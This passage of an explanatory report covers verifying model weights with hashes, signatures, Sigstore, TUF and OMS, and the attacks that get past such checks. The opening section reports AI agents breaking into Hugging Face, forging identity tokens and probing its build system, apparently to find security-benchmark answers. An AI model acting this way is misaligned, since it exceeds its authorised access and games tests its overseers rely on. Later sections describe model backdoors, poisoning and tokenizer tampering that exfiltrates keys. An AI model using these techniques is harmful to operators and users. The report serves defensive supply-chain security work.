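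### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why an operator might want such a record. In its first disclosure, the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models. It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had verified that its container images (packaged software for its servers) and published packages were clean.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, which the IT firm noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The AI agents were active from 9 to 13 July and obtained write access to source control, which holds the code for the company's own software. They used this access to open a pull request, a proposed code change, so they could probe the system that builds and tests the software. noze reports that the review found no unauthorised commits,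 branches or changes to automated workflows. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also reports that the agents obtained write permissions but that nothing unauthorised shipped.

"Verified clean" means that the images and packages matched their expected digests. That is good evidence if the expected digests were stored where the agents could not write, and much weaker evidence otherwise, but noze does not say where they were stored. It also describes no comparable check of the models. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's later statement that the agents accessed five datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected. This is more definite than "no evidence of tampering", but noze notes that no independent forensic investigation has confirmed the company's account.

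The company may well be right, since the agents seem to have been looking for answers to security benchmarks, and altering a language model would not have helped them. But the operator in the running example could have checked without relying on the company or the agents' motives. If the operator had kept the thirty digests from a download in June, comparing them with the digests of a fresh download would have shown whether the shards had changed. A commit identifier from June would also have worked if the operator fetched the files with Git and LFS.

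An operator who first downloaded the model on 11 July and had no digest from outside the hub was in a much worse position. Downloading it again in August could show that the files had changed, but not which copy was genuine. If the two copies matched, both might still have been altered. The operator would have had to ask the developer or find somebody with an older copy.

The intrusion also illustrates how any method that uses a secret key fails once an intruder has the key. The agents found a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign internal identity tokens, and used it to make valid tokens of their own. Similarly, if a developer leaves a MAC key on a machine that an intruder enters, a valid MAC no longer shows that the weights are unaltered, because the intruder could have computed it.

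### Whether people notice a mismatch

An independent reference value helps only if someone compares it properly. *Towards Usable Checksums* (Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence on this, combining a survey, a review of download pages and a laboratory experiment.

The researchers surveyed 2,000 internet users in the United States. About 71 percent of those with computers downloaded programs from sources where someone could have corrupted them, but the researchers estimated that only between 1.7 and 5.2 percent knew about checksums. About 18 percent said that seeing a checksum on a page would make them doubt the website and look elsewhere. The researchers also looked at 20 popular programs and found that 9 had the checksum on the same server as the file, where one intruder could change both. They chose the programs by hand, so this figure gives a rough idea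 of common practice but is not a reliable rate.

For the experiment, they recruited 40 students in Lausanne and gave them the exact command for computing each checksum. The students downloaded four programs and compared each SHA-256 digest with the one on the web page, while a device tracked their eyes. For the third program, the researchers had changed all but the first and last ten of the 64 characters. Fifteen students, or 38 percent, missed the difference. They looked at the digests for about 4 seconds, compared with nearly 16 seconds for the students who noticed. Those who already knew what checksums were did no better than the rest.

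This experiment probably made the attacker too strong. To match twenty chosen characters of a SHA-256 digest, an attacker would have to try about 2^80 altered files, roughly 100,000 times as many steps as Leurent and Peyrin's chosen-prefix attack on SHA-1. A realistic forgery would match fewer characters, and more people might spot it. On the other hand, the researchers had told these students to compare the digests, and most people at home never do. An operator with thirty shards would have to read 1,920 characters, which no one should try to do by eye.

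Software can compare checksums without error, but someone still has to act on the result. Cherubini and colleagues built a browser extension that checked downloads automatically, and only 40 percent of the students stopped when it warned them about a corrupted file. Many said they habitually ignored pop-ups. The researchers concluded that software should block the file unless the user deliberately releases it. For an operator, the equivalent is a loading program that does not start the model after a mismatch. Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues later ran a four-month field trial with 134 people, and *A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification* reports that automatic checking significantly reduced errors.

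### Official guidance

The 2025 baseline security requirements for AI from ETSI, a European standards body, include one that developers release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, so that recipients can verify the components' authenticity. A hash alone cannot establish authenticity, and the requirement does not specify how developers should protect the hashes from replacement. A developer could apparently comply by displaying a digest beside each shard on the hub, which would give recipients no protection on rung 2.

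In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued guidance on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems. They recommend hashes for detecting changes to data in storage and in transit, and digital signatures for authenticating trusted versions. The creator signs the original, and whoever revises it later signs the revision. The same reasoning applies to weights. An intruder who replaces a shard and its digest cannot sign the new digest without the developer's private key. The agencies suggest relying on trusted certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the identity of a key's owner.

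## How does signing a model work, and what does it add to a hash?

A digital signature lets the operator check a reference value that arrived through a channel an attacker may control. The developer generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The scheme has three operations:

(private key, public key) = KeyGen()

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

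Verify(public key, H(m), s) = accept or reject

Here m is the manifest for the release, H(m) is its SHA-256 digest and s is the signature. The developer generates the keys once and uses them to sign every new release.

On rung 2, an intruder replaces a shard and corrects its digest in the manifest. This changes H(m), so the developer's signature no longer verifies. The intruder can sign the new manifest with their own private key, but that signature fails when the operator checks it with the developer's public key. If the intruder leaves the manifest alone, they need a different shard with the same SHA-256 digest, and nobody can find one. They could also delete the signature and hope the operator assumes the release was never signed. An operator who knows a developer signs its models should therefore refuse any that arrive without a signature.

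### Where the private key enters

Most model signing uses ECDSA, which is built on points on an elliptic curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everyone starts from the same point, G. The private key is a random whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of G. Computing Q from d is quick, but on P-256, the usual curve, recovering d from Q takes an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps by the best known method.

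To sign a digest z, the developer's software picks a fresh random number k and takes r from the horizontal coordinate of kG. It then computes

t = (z + rd) / k

and publishes r and t as the signature. Division here is modular, like arithmetic on a clock face. The operator's software computes the point (z/t)G + (r/t)Q. Because Q = dG, this point equals kG if nothing has changed, and its horizontal coordinate is r.

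The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 has only 19 points, so an example can be worked by hand. Let G = (5, 1) and the private key d = 3, so that the public key is Q = 3G = (10, 6). For a digest of 10 and a nonce k = 5, the signature is r = 9 and t = 15. The operator computes 7G + 12Q = (9, 16) and accepts the signature because the first coordinate equals r. If an intruder has changed the digest to 13, the same signature gives 11G + 12Q = (7, 6), and the operator rejects it because 7 does not equal r. Computing a valid t for the new digest requires d. An intruder could try all 18 possible values of d on this curve, which is why real curves have about 2^256 points.

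The number k has to stay secret too. If the software uses the same k for two different digests, anyone can subtract one equation from the other, find k and then find the private key.

### Trusting a public key

An intruder who can make the operator use the wrong public key can still pass off altered weights, so the operator now has to trust a key instead of a digest. For a single release, this helps the operator little, because a 64-byte P-256 public key needs as safe a channel as a 32-byte digest. Signing becomes useful from the second release onward, because a key obtained safely once can check every manifest the developer signs with it, whereas each new manifest would otherwise need its own digest sent over a safe channel.

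*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) argues that a pinned hash cannot show whether the bytes were ever the right ones. A signature is evidence that they were, but only if the signer intended to release those bytes and kept the key safe.

Getting the right key to people is still difficult. Josefsson (2026), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, writes that key distribution has always troubled PGP, and suggests this may be because its users tried to solve a problem that newer signing tools have given up on. For example, customers following the instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* download a model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from NVIDIA's own catalogue service. An intruder who controlled that service could give a new customer forged versions of all three, but a customer who had kept the certificate from an earlier visit would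 notice that the signature no longer verified.

### The OMS format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, formalised a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) in June 2025. NVIDIA, IBM and Red Hat all use it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format's contents.

The signing tool first hashes every file in the model's folder and lists each path with its digest in a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that signing each file separately would let people mix signed files from different releases, and that an attacker could do this on purpose with every signature still valid. Hashing the whole release as one stream would be slower, because the tool could not process several files at once, and it would prevent partial checks. According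 to the Coalition for Secure AI, partial checks matter when a hub stores the same model in several file formats and the operator needs only one.

The tool then places the manifest in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software. The statement identifies the claim's subject and type, and can include further details. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests also computing a root hash, a single digest that represents the whole model, so that other documents can refer to it.

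The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) then holds the statement and the signature together. The signature covers both the statement and a label for its document type, so nobody can present a signature on one type of document as a signature on another.

The tool saves the envelope in a file called a Sigstore bundle, named after the open-source signing project Sigstore. The bundle also contains material for checking the signature, such as a certificate. It is stored alongside the model, usually as model.sig, and the model's own files do not change. For a model with thirty shards and half a dozen smaller files, the bundle would take up roughly ten kilobytes.

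### What verification catches

The operator's tool checks the signature, extracts the manifest, hashes the files on disk and compares the resulting digests with those in the manifest. Suppose a download of the example model has several faults. The table gives the first four characters of invented digests.

| File | Signed manifest | Operator's disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00030.safetensors | 3f9a | 3f9a | Match |
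| model-00002-of-00030.safetensors | 81c4 | e07b | Changed: verification fails |
| tokenizer_config.json | 5d20 | No such file | Missing: verification fails |
| custom_code.py | Not listed | a6f1 | Extra: verification fails |
| .gitattributes | Not listed | 77be | Ignored |
| model.sig | Not listed | c2d8 | Ignored |

Red Hat signed an IBM Granite model, deleted its configuration file and then tried to verify the model. Verification failed with the error "Signature mismatch". The message could mislead an operator, because the signature on the manifest was still valid and only the files had changed.

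Rejecting extra files matters because some loading software runs code it finds in a model's folder. IBM's *Signature verification*, a guide for Granite models, tells users to make sure that no files have been added, removed or modified. It also tells them to fetch the weights with Git LFS first, because verification would fail if the folder still contained the small pointer files in place of the shards.

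The manifest cannot list the signature file, which does not exist until the tool has signed. The tool also skips Git-related files by default, and the operator can tell it to skip others. An attacker can change any skipped file without making verification fail. If a chat template fails the check and the operator responds by skipping it, the signature no longer protects the template, which formats every conversation with the model.

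### Bare keys, certificates and keyless signing

An attacker can put their own key or certificate in a bundle, so the operator has to decide beforehand whose signature to accept. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) notes that signing has a default configuration but verification does not, because there are "no sensible defaults" for it.

| Option | What the operator must know | What an attacker needs to sign as the developer |
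|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The developer's public key | The private key |
| Certificate | An authority's root certificate and the developer's name | The private key, or a false certificate from the authority |
| Keyless | The developer's login identity and who runs the login | The login, or a false certificate from Sigstore's authority |

A bare key is the simplest choice for a developer with a few known customers. It carries no name or expiry date, so if someone steals it, the developer has to tell each customer separately. The developer can keep the key in a hardware device that signs on request and never releases it, so an intruder could use the key only while they had access to the device.

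A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a particular developer. The developer can later switch to a new key and get a new certificate, and customers who trust the authority don't have to do anything. A self-signed certificate has no authority behind it, so it gives the operator little more than the public key alone would.

Long-lived private keys can leak. The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is a poor example of this, though the Coalition for Secure AI cites it, because the intruders did not need to steal the key. They inserted their code before the company signed its software.

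With keyless signing, the developer doesn't have to keep a long-lived key, because the tool generates a new key pair for each signature. The developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the login service issues a token confirming who they are. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the new public key to that identity. The tool signs the manifest, discards the private key and records the event in a public log. An automated training system can follow the same steps under its own identity.

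The operator then checks that the certificate names the expected identity and login provider. Checking the provider matters because a careless or dishonest one could vouch for an email address that the signer doesn't own. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signature remains verifiable after the certificate expires. The log entry shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

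### How the log exposes unexpected signatures

Sigstore's log is append-only, which means that its operators can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. It uses a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. With four entries whose digests are a, b, c and d, the top of the tree is

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that c is in the log, the log's server supplies d and H(a ‖ b). The operator's tool then recomputes the root and compares it with the one the log has signed. For a billion entries, the proof takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The developer stores this proof in the bundle.

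Suppose the developer signed releases on 3 June and 9 July, and a program that monitors the log reports a third signature under the same identity on 12 July. The developer now knows that somebody else has used the login or obtained a false certificate, and can secure the account and warn customers. The attacker cannot avoid detection by leaving the signature out of the log, because the operator's tool rejects a keyless signature that has no proof of inclusion. A thief with a bare key could sign without a log entry, and the developer might learn of the theft only when an altered model was found.

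The log does not stop anyone from loading the altered model in the meantime, and it is useful only if the developer monitors it. *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the protection when it claims that the log prevents a rogue insider from passing off new models as the company's. An insider who can use the company's identity can still do this, but will leave a public record.

Google makes a similar claim when recommending keyless signing as the default. It says the log rules out split-view attacks, in which different people receive different versions, so that "any user would get the exact same model". But a dishonest developer could sign two versions of a model and send one to a chosen customer. Both signatures would be in the log and both would verify, so someone would have to notice the second entry and ask about it to uncover the attack.

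The log's operators could also show different histories to different people. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the signed roots they received. Josefsson does not consider Sigstore's dependence on a central log a major problem, because monitors and witnesses can check it. Companies that do not want to publish the names and times of their signings can run a private log, but then fewer outsiders can monitor it.

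### Who signs models

NVIDIA has the clearest record of adopting model signing. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue just before publication, and it marks each with a badge. These include a 131 GB copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, about the size of the model in the running example. The signature on that copy shows that NVIDIA released those files, but only Meta's signature could show that they match what Meta released.

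IBM signs Granite models with the keyless method and runs its own login provider, but describes the feature as experimental. Red Hat said in 2025 that the signing work was not part of its supported products. It has since released its own build of the signing tool, which Red Hat's *Model Transparency* describes as a Tech Preview. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* reports that the company also ships software that verifies a model before a workload starts. Sigstore's own package was still labeled alpha in October 2025, six months after Google announced a stable version.

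Google helped write the library and tried it on Kaggle, the model hub it owns. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) states that the partners integrated OMS into Kaggle, but then describes an experiment and a prototype, so it is not good evidence that Kaggle routinely signs models. In the prototype, the hub automatically signs each upload with the uploader's hub identity.

This is convenient, but it makes the hub the login provider as well as the distributor. An intruder who could forge the hub's identity tokens could obtain certificates in any uploader's name. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 forged internal identity tokens, so this kind of attack is plausible. The log would still record the false signatures, but authors would have to monitor it to notice them.

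Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced that it signs models or checks OMS signatures. Developers can upload a signature as an ordinary file. The hub also lets them sign Git commits with a PGP key. A commit signature covers the weights indirectly, through the commit's SHA-1 identifiers and the SHA-256 digests in the LFS pointers.

There is little evidence on whether the largest open-weight developers sign their models. OpenSSF thanks people at Meta for contributing to OMS, but neither its announcements nor the Coalition for Secure AI's paper names Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team or Mistral as signing the weights they release, though some of them may. Adoption appears low overall. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that many open repositories give limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin, and *Conjunctive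 Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* finds that publishers on open hubs rarely sign whole releases. For most downloads, the operator probably has no signature from the developer to check.

### The IETF draft on model lifecycles

A more ambitious proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), defines a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployment and each output. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so an auditor could follow the records from an output back to the training data.

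The draft uses three levels of signing keys. A root key is kept in protected hardware, lasts for years, and signs the keys for each model family, which last for months. Separate keys for signing outputs last for days or weeks. Customers fetch the public keys from a list on the provider's website. If a key is compromised, the provider removes it from the list and publishes a notice.

For large models, the draft hashes each layer's weights separately and combines the results in a Merkle tree. OMS hashes files, so merging the thirty shards into one file breaks an OMS signature even if every weight stays the same. The draft's combined hash could stay the same after such a merge. But its weight record has no field for the tokenizer or chat template, so an attacker could alter these without changing the record. The draft also requires the weights to be in "canonical order" without defining that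 order, so two programs could compute different hashes for the same model.

The IETF has not adopted the proposal as a standard. Sharif submitted it as an individual, as Liu and Tsai note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), and the label "Standards Track" refers to the status he intends for it. Anyone may submit such a draft, and each version is valid for at most six months. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, expired on 2 October.

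### Signature algorithms and quantum computers

Sharif's draft uses ECDSA on P-256. Sigstore's 2025 documentation uses the same curve for its example key, and also allows P-384 and P-521 for keys in hardware devices. An attacker with a sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key on any of these curves, then sign altered weights as the developer. No such computer is known to exist. SHA-256 is in much less danger because the best general quantum search would still need about 2^128 steps to find a second preimage.

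Sharif's draft leaves post-quantum signatures to a future revision and names ML-DSA, which NIST has published as FIPS 204. The smallest version has a 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature, compared with 64 bytes each for P-256. The increase is negligible next to 140 GB of weights, but it matters more for a public log, which has to store and serve a larger signature and certificate for every entry.

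To move away from ECDSA, developers would need new keys as well as a new algorithm in the signing tool, and operators would have to obtain the new public keys safely. A developer could sign the new public key with the old private key, but only while the old key was still secure. Operators would eventually have to reject ECDSA signatures, because attackers could otherwise keep forging them. Before then, developers would have to re-sign any old releases that people still used.

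Keyless signing has more parts to replace. An attacker would gain little by recovering one of its temporary keys, because the key's certificate lasts only minutes and the log shows when the key was in use. The greater danger is to the long-lived keys of the certificate authority, the log and the login providers. An attacker who recovered a login provider's key could forge a token in the developer's name and receive a genuine certificate, even if Sigstore had already moved its own keys to ML-DSA.

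## How can a harmful or outdated model still pass a signature check?

A valid signature proves only that someone holding a particular private key signed a particular manifest. The signer might not be the developer, and the release might be an old one. The manifest might leave out files that the software will load, or someone might have tampered with the model before the developer signed it. An attacker who cannot forge a signature can exploit any of these gaps or delete the signature.

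### A valid signature from the wrong signer

In 2023 the company Mithril Security put an altered language model on Hugging Face to show how easily one could spread. Huynh and Hardouin describe the work in *PoisonGPT*. They started from GPT-J-6B, an open model by the research group EleutherAI, and edited it with ROME, a method that changes one block of weights to give the model a new answer about a chosen subject. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, a notice on the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI but did not mention the planted falsehood.

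Huynh and Hardouin do not mention signing the model, but they could easily have done so. A keyless signature made with their own login would have come with a genuine certificate, and the manifest would have matched every file. A tool that checked only whether the signature was valid would have accepted the model.

Google argues that signatures make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the altered model either fails verification or can be traced to the attacker. Tracing the attacker doesn't protect an operator who is already running the model. For verification to fail before then, the operator has to record the expected signer and login provider before looking at the download. If the operator's script instead takes the signer's name from the bundle it is checking, every correctly signed model passes, whoever signed it. Copying the name from the model's page has the same flaw, because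 in an attack like PoisonGPT the impostor also wrote the page.

The operator could take the expected identity from a contract, the developer's website or an earlier release they have reason to trust. The software can then compare it character by character, so a missing "h" makes the check fail. Someone could still misread the name when first recording it, but they only have to get it right once.

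An attack in May 2026 suggests that impersonation is harder to defend against than Huynh and Hardouin thought. They considered the defense fairly easy because impersonation relied on a user's mistake and Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the group's real account. The security company HiddenLayer describes the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word into a repository under the name Open-OSS. The copy reached the top of the hub's trending list, where users could find it without mistyping a name, and had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers, and all but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated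 patterns.

In that case the harm came from a loading script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. One function in the script was named as if it verified checksums, but it fetched and ran the attacker's commands. The repository would have failed a check that OpenAI was the signer, but operators can make that check only if OpenAI signs the genuine model.

### An old release with a valid signature

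Suppose the June release of the 70-billion-parameter model had a flaw in its chat template that let users bypass the model's safeguards, and the developer fixed it in July. The developer signed both releases. An intruder who controls the hub can give the June files and the June signature to everyone who asks for the latest version. Every digest matches, and the July release does not invalidate the June signature, so the check passes.

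The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for protecting software updates against this and related attacks. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF's *Security* page distinguishes a rollback attack, in which the client receives files older than those it has already received, from a freeze attack, in which the client keeps receiving the files it already has and cannot detect newer ones.

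TUF divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where the private keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys trusted for each role | Offline |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version number of each current targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the current snapshot | Online, because an automatic process signs often |

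The operator's software starts with a safely obtained copy of the root file. It fetches the timestamp, which identifies the current snapshot. The snapshot identifies the current targets list, which gives the digests of the model's files. Every signed document has a version number and an expiry date.

The version numbers stop rollbacks. If the operator's software has already accepted snapshot 7, it refuses snapshot 6. A new operator has no saved version to compare, so their software relies on the expiry date. If each timestamp is valid for one day, every timestamp from June has expired by the time the intruder replays it in mid-July, and the software stops and reports a possible freeze attack. The intruder can still replay yesterday's timestamp for a few hours or block the download, but cannot keep the operator on an old release for long without the software detecting it. This assumes that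 the operator's clock is right.

Separating the signing roles limits the damage if a key is stolen. The timestamp key is the most exposed because it has to stay online. A thief who takes it can keep users on an outdated version until the snapshot expires, but cannot use it to approve altered weights, because the software accepts file digests only from the targets role.

Version numbers also enable what TUF calls a fast-forward attack. An intruder who briefly controls the snapshot and timestamp keys could sign version 1,000,000, making the developer's genuine version 8 look like a rollback. To recover, the root role issues new keys, and software that detects the change deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot.

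Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the constant re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The threat is probably narrower still for model weights, since operators usually choose a release deliberately and test it before use. An operator who has recorded the digest of the July manifest cannot be fooled with June's files. A keyless signature also comes with a record of when the developer signed, so an operator who knows the July release date can reject a signature from June. Even with these precautions, the operator still won't learn when the developer replaces the July release, so automatic updates need something like TUF's expiry dates.

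### Files that the signature does not cover

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, from August 2026, tests what an attacker can do when a publisher signs the weights but not the files around them. The attack uses a metadata file containing settings and a wrapper, a program that builds the prompt and formats the model's answer. The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and puts two values in the metadata: an HMAC of the marker and a SHA-256 digest of the wrapper, ignoring spacing and comments. Each time the model answers, the wrapper recomputes both values and alters the answer only if both match those in the metadata. Someone who inspects only the metadata sees two harmless-looking digests.

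The researchers tested this on fifteen open and closed models, using a harmless banner in place of a malicious change. In the main test of five models, the banner got through in 91 to 100 percent of cases with no defence. Scanning the metadata or the wrapper, or filtering suspicious text, reduced this to between 68 and 80 percent, and signing only the weights and packages reduced it to between 75 and 82 percent. It is hard to see why signing would remove any banners, since a signature on the weights does not affect a wrapper, so these figures are less reliable than the mechanism. Scores on six of the seven benchmarks moved by less than two percentage points, so an operator who looked only at those scores would have noticed nothing.

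The complete attack would be harder for an outsider than those success rates suggest, because the secret key for the HMAC is not in the published files and somebody has to supply it on the machine that runs the model. But an attacker who cared less about concealment would not need the key, because a wrapper is a program and can change answers without checking anything first.

The researchers concede that signing and verifying the whole bundle prevents their attack "by construction". This is a convincing remedy for files the developer supplies, but many operators write their own wrappers, which the developer's signature cannot cover. Such an operator could list both the developer's files and their own in a second manifest and sign it with their own key.

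An attacker can do even more by changing one line of the tokenizer. A language model produces a series of numbers, and the tokenizer looks up the piece of text that each number represents. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), a report on HiddenLayer's own site, shows that changing the text for one number changes the output wherever the model produces that number, even though the weights do the same calculation as before.

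Divyanshu demonstrated three such changes, using entries from the vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The first routed every web address the model wrote through an attacker's server. The second turned a command for listing files into one that deleted a file. The third added an instruction whenever the model called another program, and that instruction could send the machine's passwords and access keys to the attacker. The attacker only needs to edit the tokenizer file before the operator loads it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, does not rebuild the vocabulary, so any model developed from the altered copy also contains the change.

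An attacker can also alter what goes into the model. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes a changed tokenizer that makes a model interpret "deny" as "allow". The attacker can do this by editing the tokenizer file or the folder where software caches it.

HiddenLayer recommends signing the entire model package. It has some stake in this advice because it helped launch the OMS software library, but the advice follows from how the attack works. A manifest that lists the tokenizer file will expose the edit. In the GGUF format, the vocabulary and the weights share one file, so an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the file covers both. A digest of the weights alone would not reveal the change.

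### Stolen keys and tampered builds

On rung 3 of the ladder, the attacker gets the developer's real signature onto a harmful file. The best-known example from ordinary software is the SolarWinds attack of 2020. Intruders put malware on the machine that built the company's network-management program, and the malware swapped in altered source code during the build. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a routine update, which thousands of customers installed. The signature was genuine, so checking it could not have helped them. An intruder could do the same to a model by altering a shard after training but before signing.

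Threshold signing makes stolen keys harder to misuse. A developer might create three keys and tell operators to accept a release only if it is signed with at least two of them. If a thief has an independent 5 percent chance of stealing each key, the chance of stealing at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. TUF supports thresholds for all its roles, and holders of the root keys can replace a stolen key before the thief reaches the threshold.

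Requiring a threshold of signers would have done little to protect SolarWinds if every signer had approved the output of the same infected machine. To catch that kind of attack, the signers need to obtain the digests independently. For a model, one signer might record the digests as soon as training ends and another recompute them just before publication.

A transparency log has a similar weakness. If the developer unknowingly signs altered weights on the expected day, the log entry looks perfectly normal.

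Build provenance covers what happens before signing. It is a signed statement from the system that built a file, describing the inputs and the process. Its main specification is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). If SolarWinds had used an outside package whose provenance listed an unexpected source or build system, it could have rejected the package. Provenance is much less useful when an intruder corrupts the expected build system, as an attack on the computer-vision company Ultralytics showed in December 2024.

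Ultralytics distributes its software through PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), attackers compromised the project's automated workflows on GitHub and then the token it used to publish packages. They released four malicious versions, and Socket reports that these contained code for mining cryptocurrency. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first version appeared on 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours, the second lasted about an hour the next day, and the attackers published the other two on 7 December without using the GitHub workflow.

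The first two versions had valid provenance. The attackers had tampered with a cache of files that the build reuses, and the project's real workflow then built the package from it. Ultralytics's chief executive said the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. William Woodruff, whose company Trail of Bits helped build that system, responded by pointing to the valid attestations. Woodruff's account fits better, because the attestations correctly identified the workflow that had produced the files. They could not show whether anyone had tampered with what that workflow used. A user who required provenance from that workflow would have accepted the first two versions and rejected the last two.

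Google has proposed applying SLSA to models by treating training as a build and the training data as an input. The signed record would link the finished weights to the code and datasets used, and reveal any later swap. Google acknowledged that SLSA needed more work to describe datasets and pretrained models. It also suggested existing build platforms as a simple solution only for training that does not need specialised processors, which excludes a 70-billion-parameter model.

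Such a record of training is also hard to check. People can sometimes verify a claim about ordinary software by rebuilding the program and comparing digests. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce a model's exact weights, and that repeating the training would often cost too much anyway. The operator therefore has to trust the system that recorded the training.

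### Backdoors that were there before signing

A developer can also sign a harmful model even when every key is secure and every machine works properly. The developer might have trained a backdoor into the model on purpose, or might have unknowingly used poisoned training data or built on someone else's backdoored model.

No integrity check can detect the backdoor, because the files match the digests that the developer signed. The operator's tool could expose it only by comparing the files with the digests of a clean version, which may never have existed.

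Testing might find the backdoor, but only if someone tries the right input. Huynh and Hardouin found that their altered model differed from the original by only 0.1 percent in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. But nobody would expect ToxiGen to reveal a false claim about the Moon landing, and a tester who asked about the landing would have found it immediately. A trigger made of eight particular tokens in order, from a vocabulary of 100,000, would be far harder to find, because there would be 10^40 possible sequences to try.

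Some harmful changes have no effect in the model that the developer signs. In *The Trojan in the Vocabulary*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) engineered a single token that is inert in its original model but becomes malicious after a tokenizer transplant, which aligns the vocabularies of two model families so that people can combine their abilities. The first developer could test and sign the original model honestly, and the second could sign the combined model without knowing that the token had become malicious. Other attacks use weights that behave badly only after quantization.

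If somebody discovers a backdoor in a released model, every operator can use the signed digests to check whether they hold the affected release. The release will still pass a signature check, because the developer cannot undo the signature. Under TUF, the developer can publish a new targets list without the bad release, and software that follows the current list will no longer fetch it. Operators who have already installed the model need a separate warning.

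### A deleted signature

If the operator's loading program checks a signature only when it finds one, an intruder can alter a shard and delete the signature file. The program then loads the altered model without reporting a mismatch, because it has no signed manifest to compare with the files.

The program therefore has to treat a missing signature as a failed one. In TUF, if a document lacks the required signatures, the software discards it, stops the update and reports the problem. It also stops if the requested file is not on the signed list.

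This rule is hard to apply to every model on a public hub, since most of them appear to be unsigned. As a practical compromise, the operator can keep a list of developers who sign their models, with the identity expected for each, and refuse any unsigned release from them. The list has to be stored where an intruder on the hub cannot edit it. If a model's own settings could exempt it from the signature check, an intruder who altered the model could change those settings too.

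If a developer is not on the list, the operator can ask whether they sign their releases, or search the public log for earlier signatures under the developer's identity. An empty search does not prove that the developer doesn't sign releases, because signing with a bare key may leave no entry in the log.

The program must also refuse to load a model when verification cannot finish. An intruder might replace the signature with an unreadable file, or block the connection to a service that the checking tool needs. If the program then shows a warning and loads the model anyway, the intruder gains as much as by deleting the signature. A network fault will sometimes keep a genuine model out of service under this rule, so operators need a way to make exceptions. A named person should approve each exception after checking the files against a digest from another source.

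## Does a signature still protect a model after it is quantized?

Many operators cannot fit 140 GB of weights on their hardware. If the operator in the running example has only a single workstation, they will want a quantized copy. At about 4.5 bits per weight, 70 billion parameters take up about 40 GB. The hub may well already have one, uploaded by a volunteer with no connection to the developer. The developer's signature cannot verify this copy, because the file's digest is not in the signed manifest.

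The volunteer can sign the file too. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, anyone who derives a new model from an old one, by quantizing it or training it further, must generate a new signature for the new model. The volunteer's signature shows who signed the 4-bit file, but not whether the file came from the developer's weights. Liu and Tsai point out in their October 2026 preprint that a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file. The volunteer could also sign a statement of the inputs and process they used, but a dishonest volunteer could lie in it.

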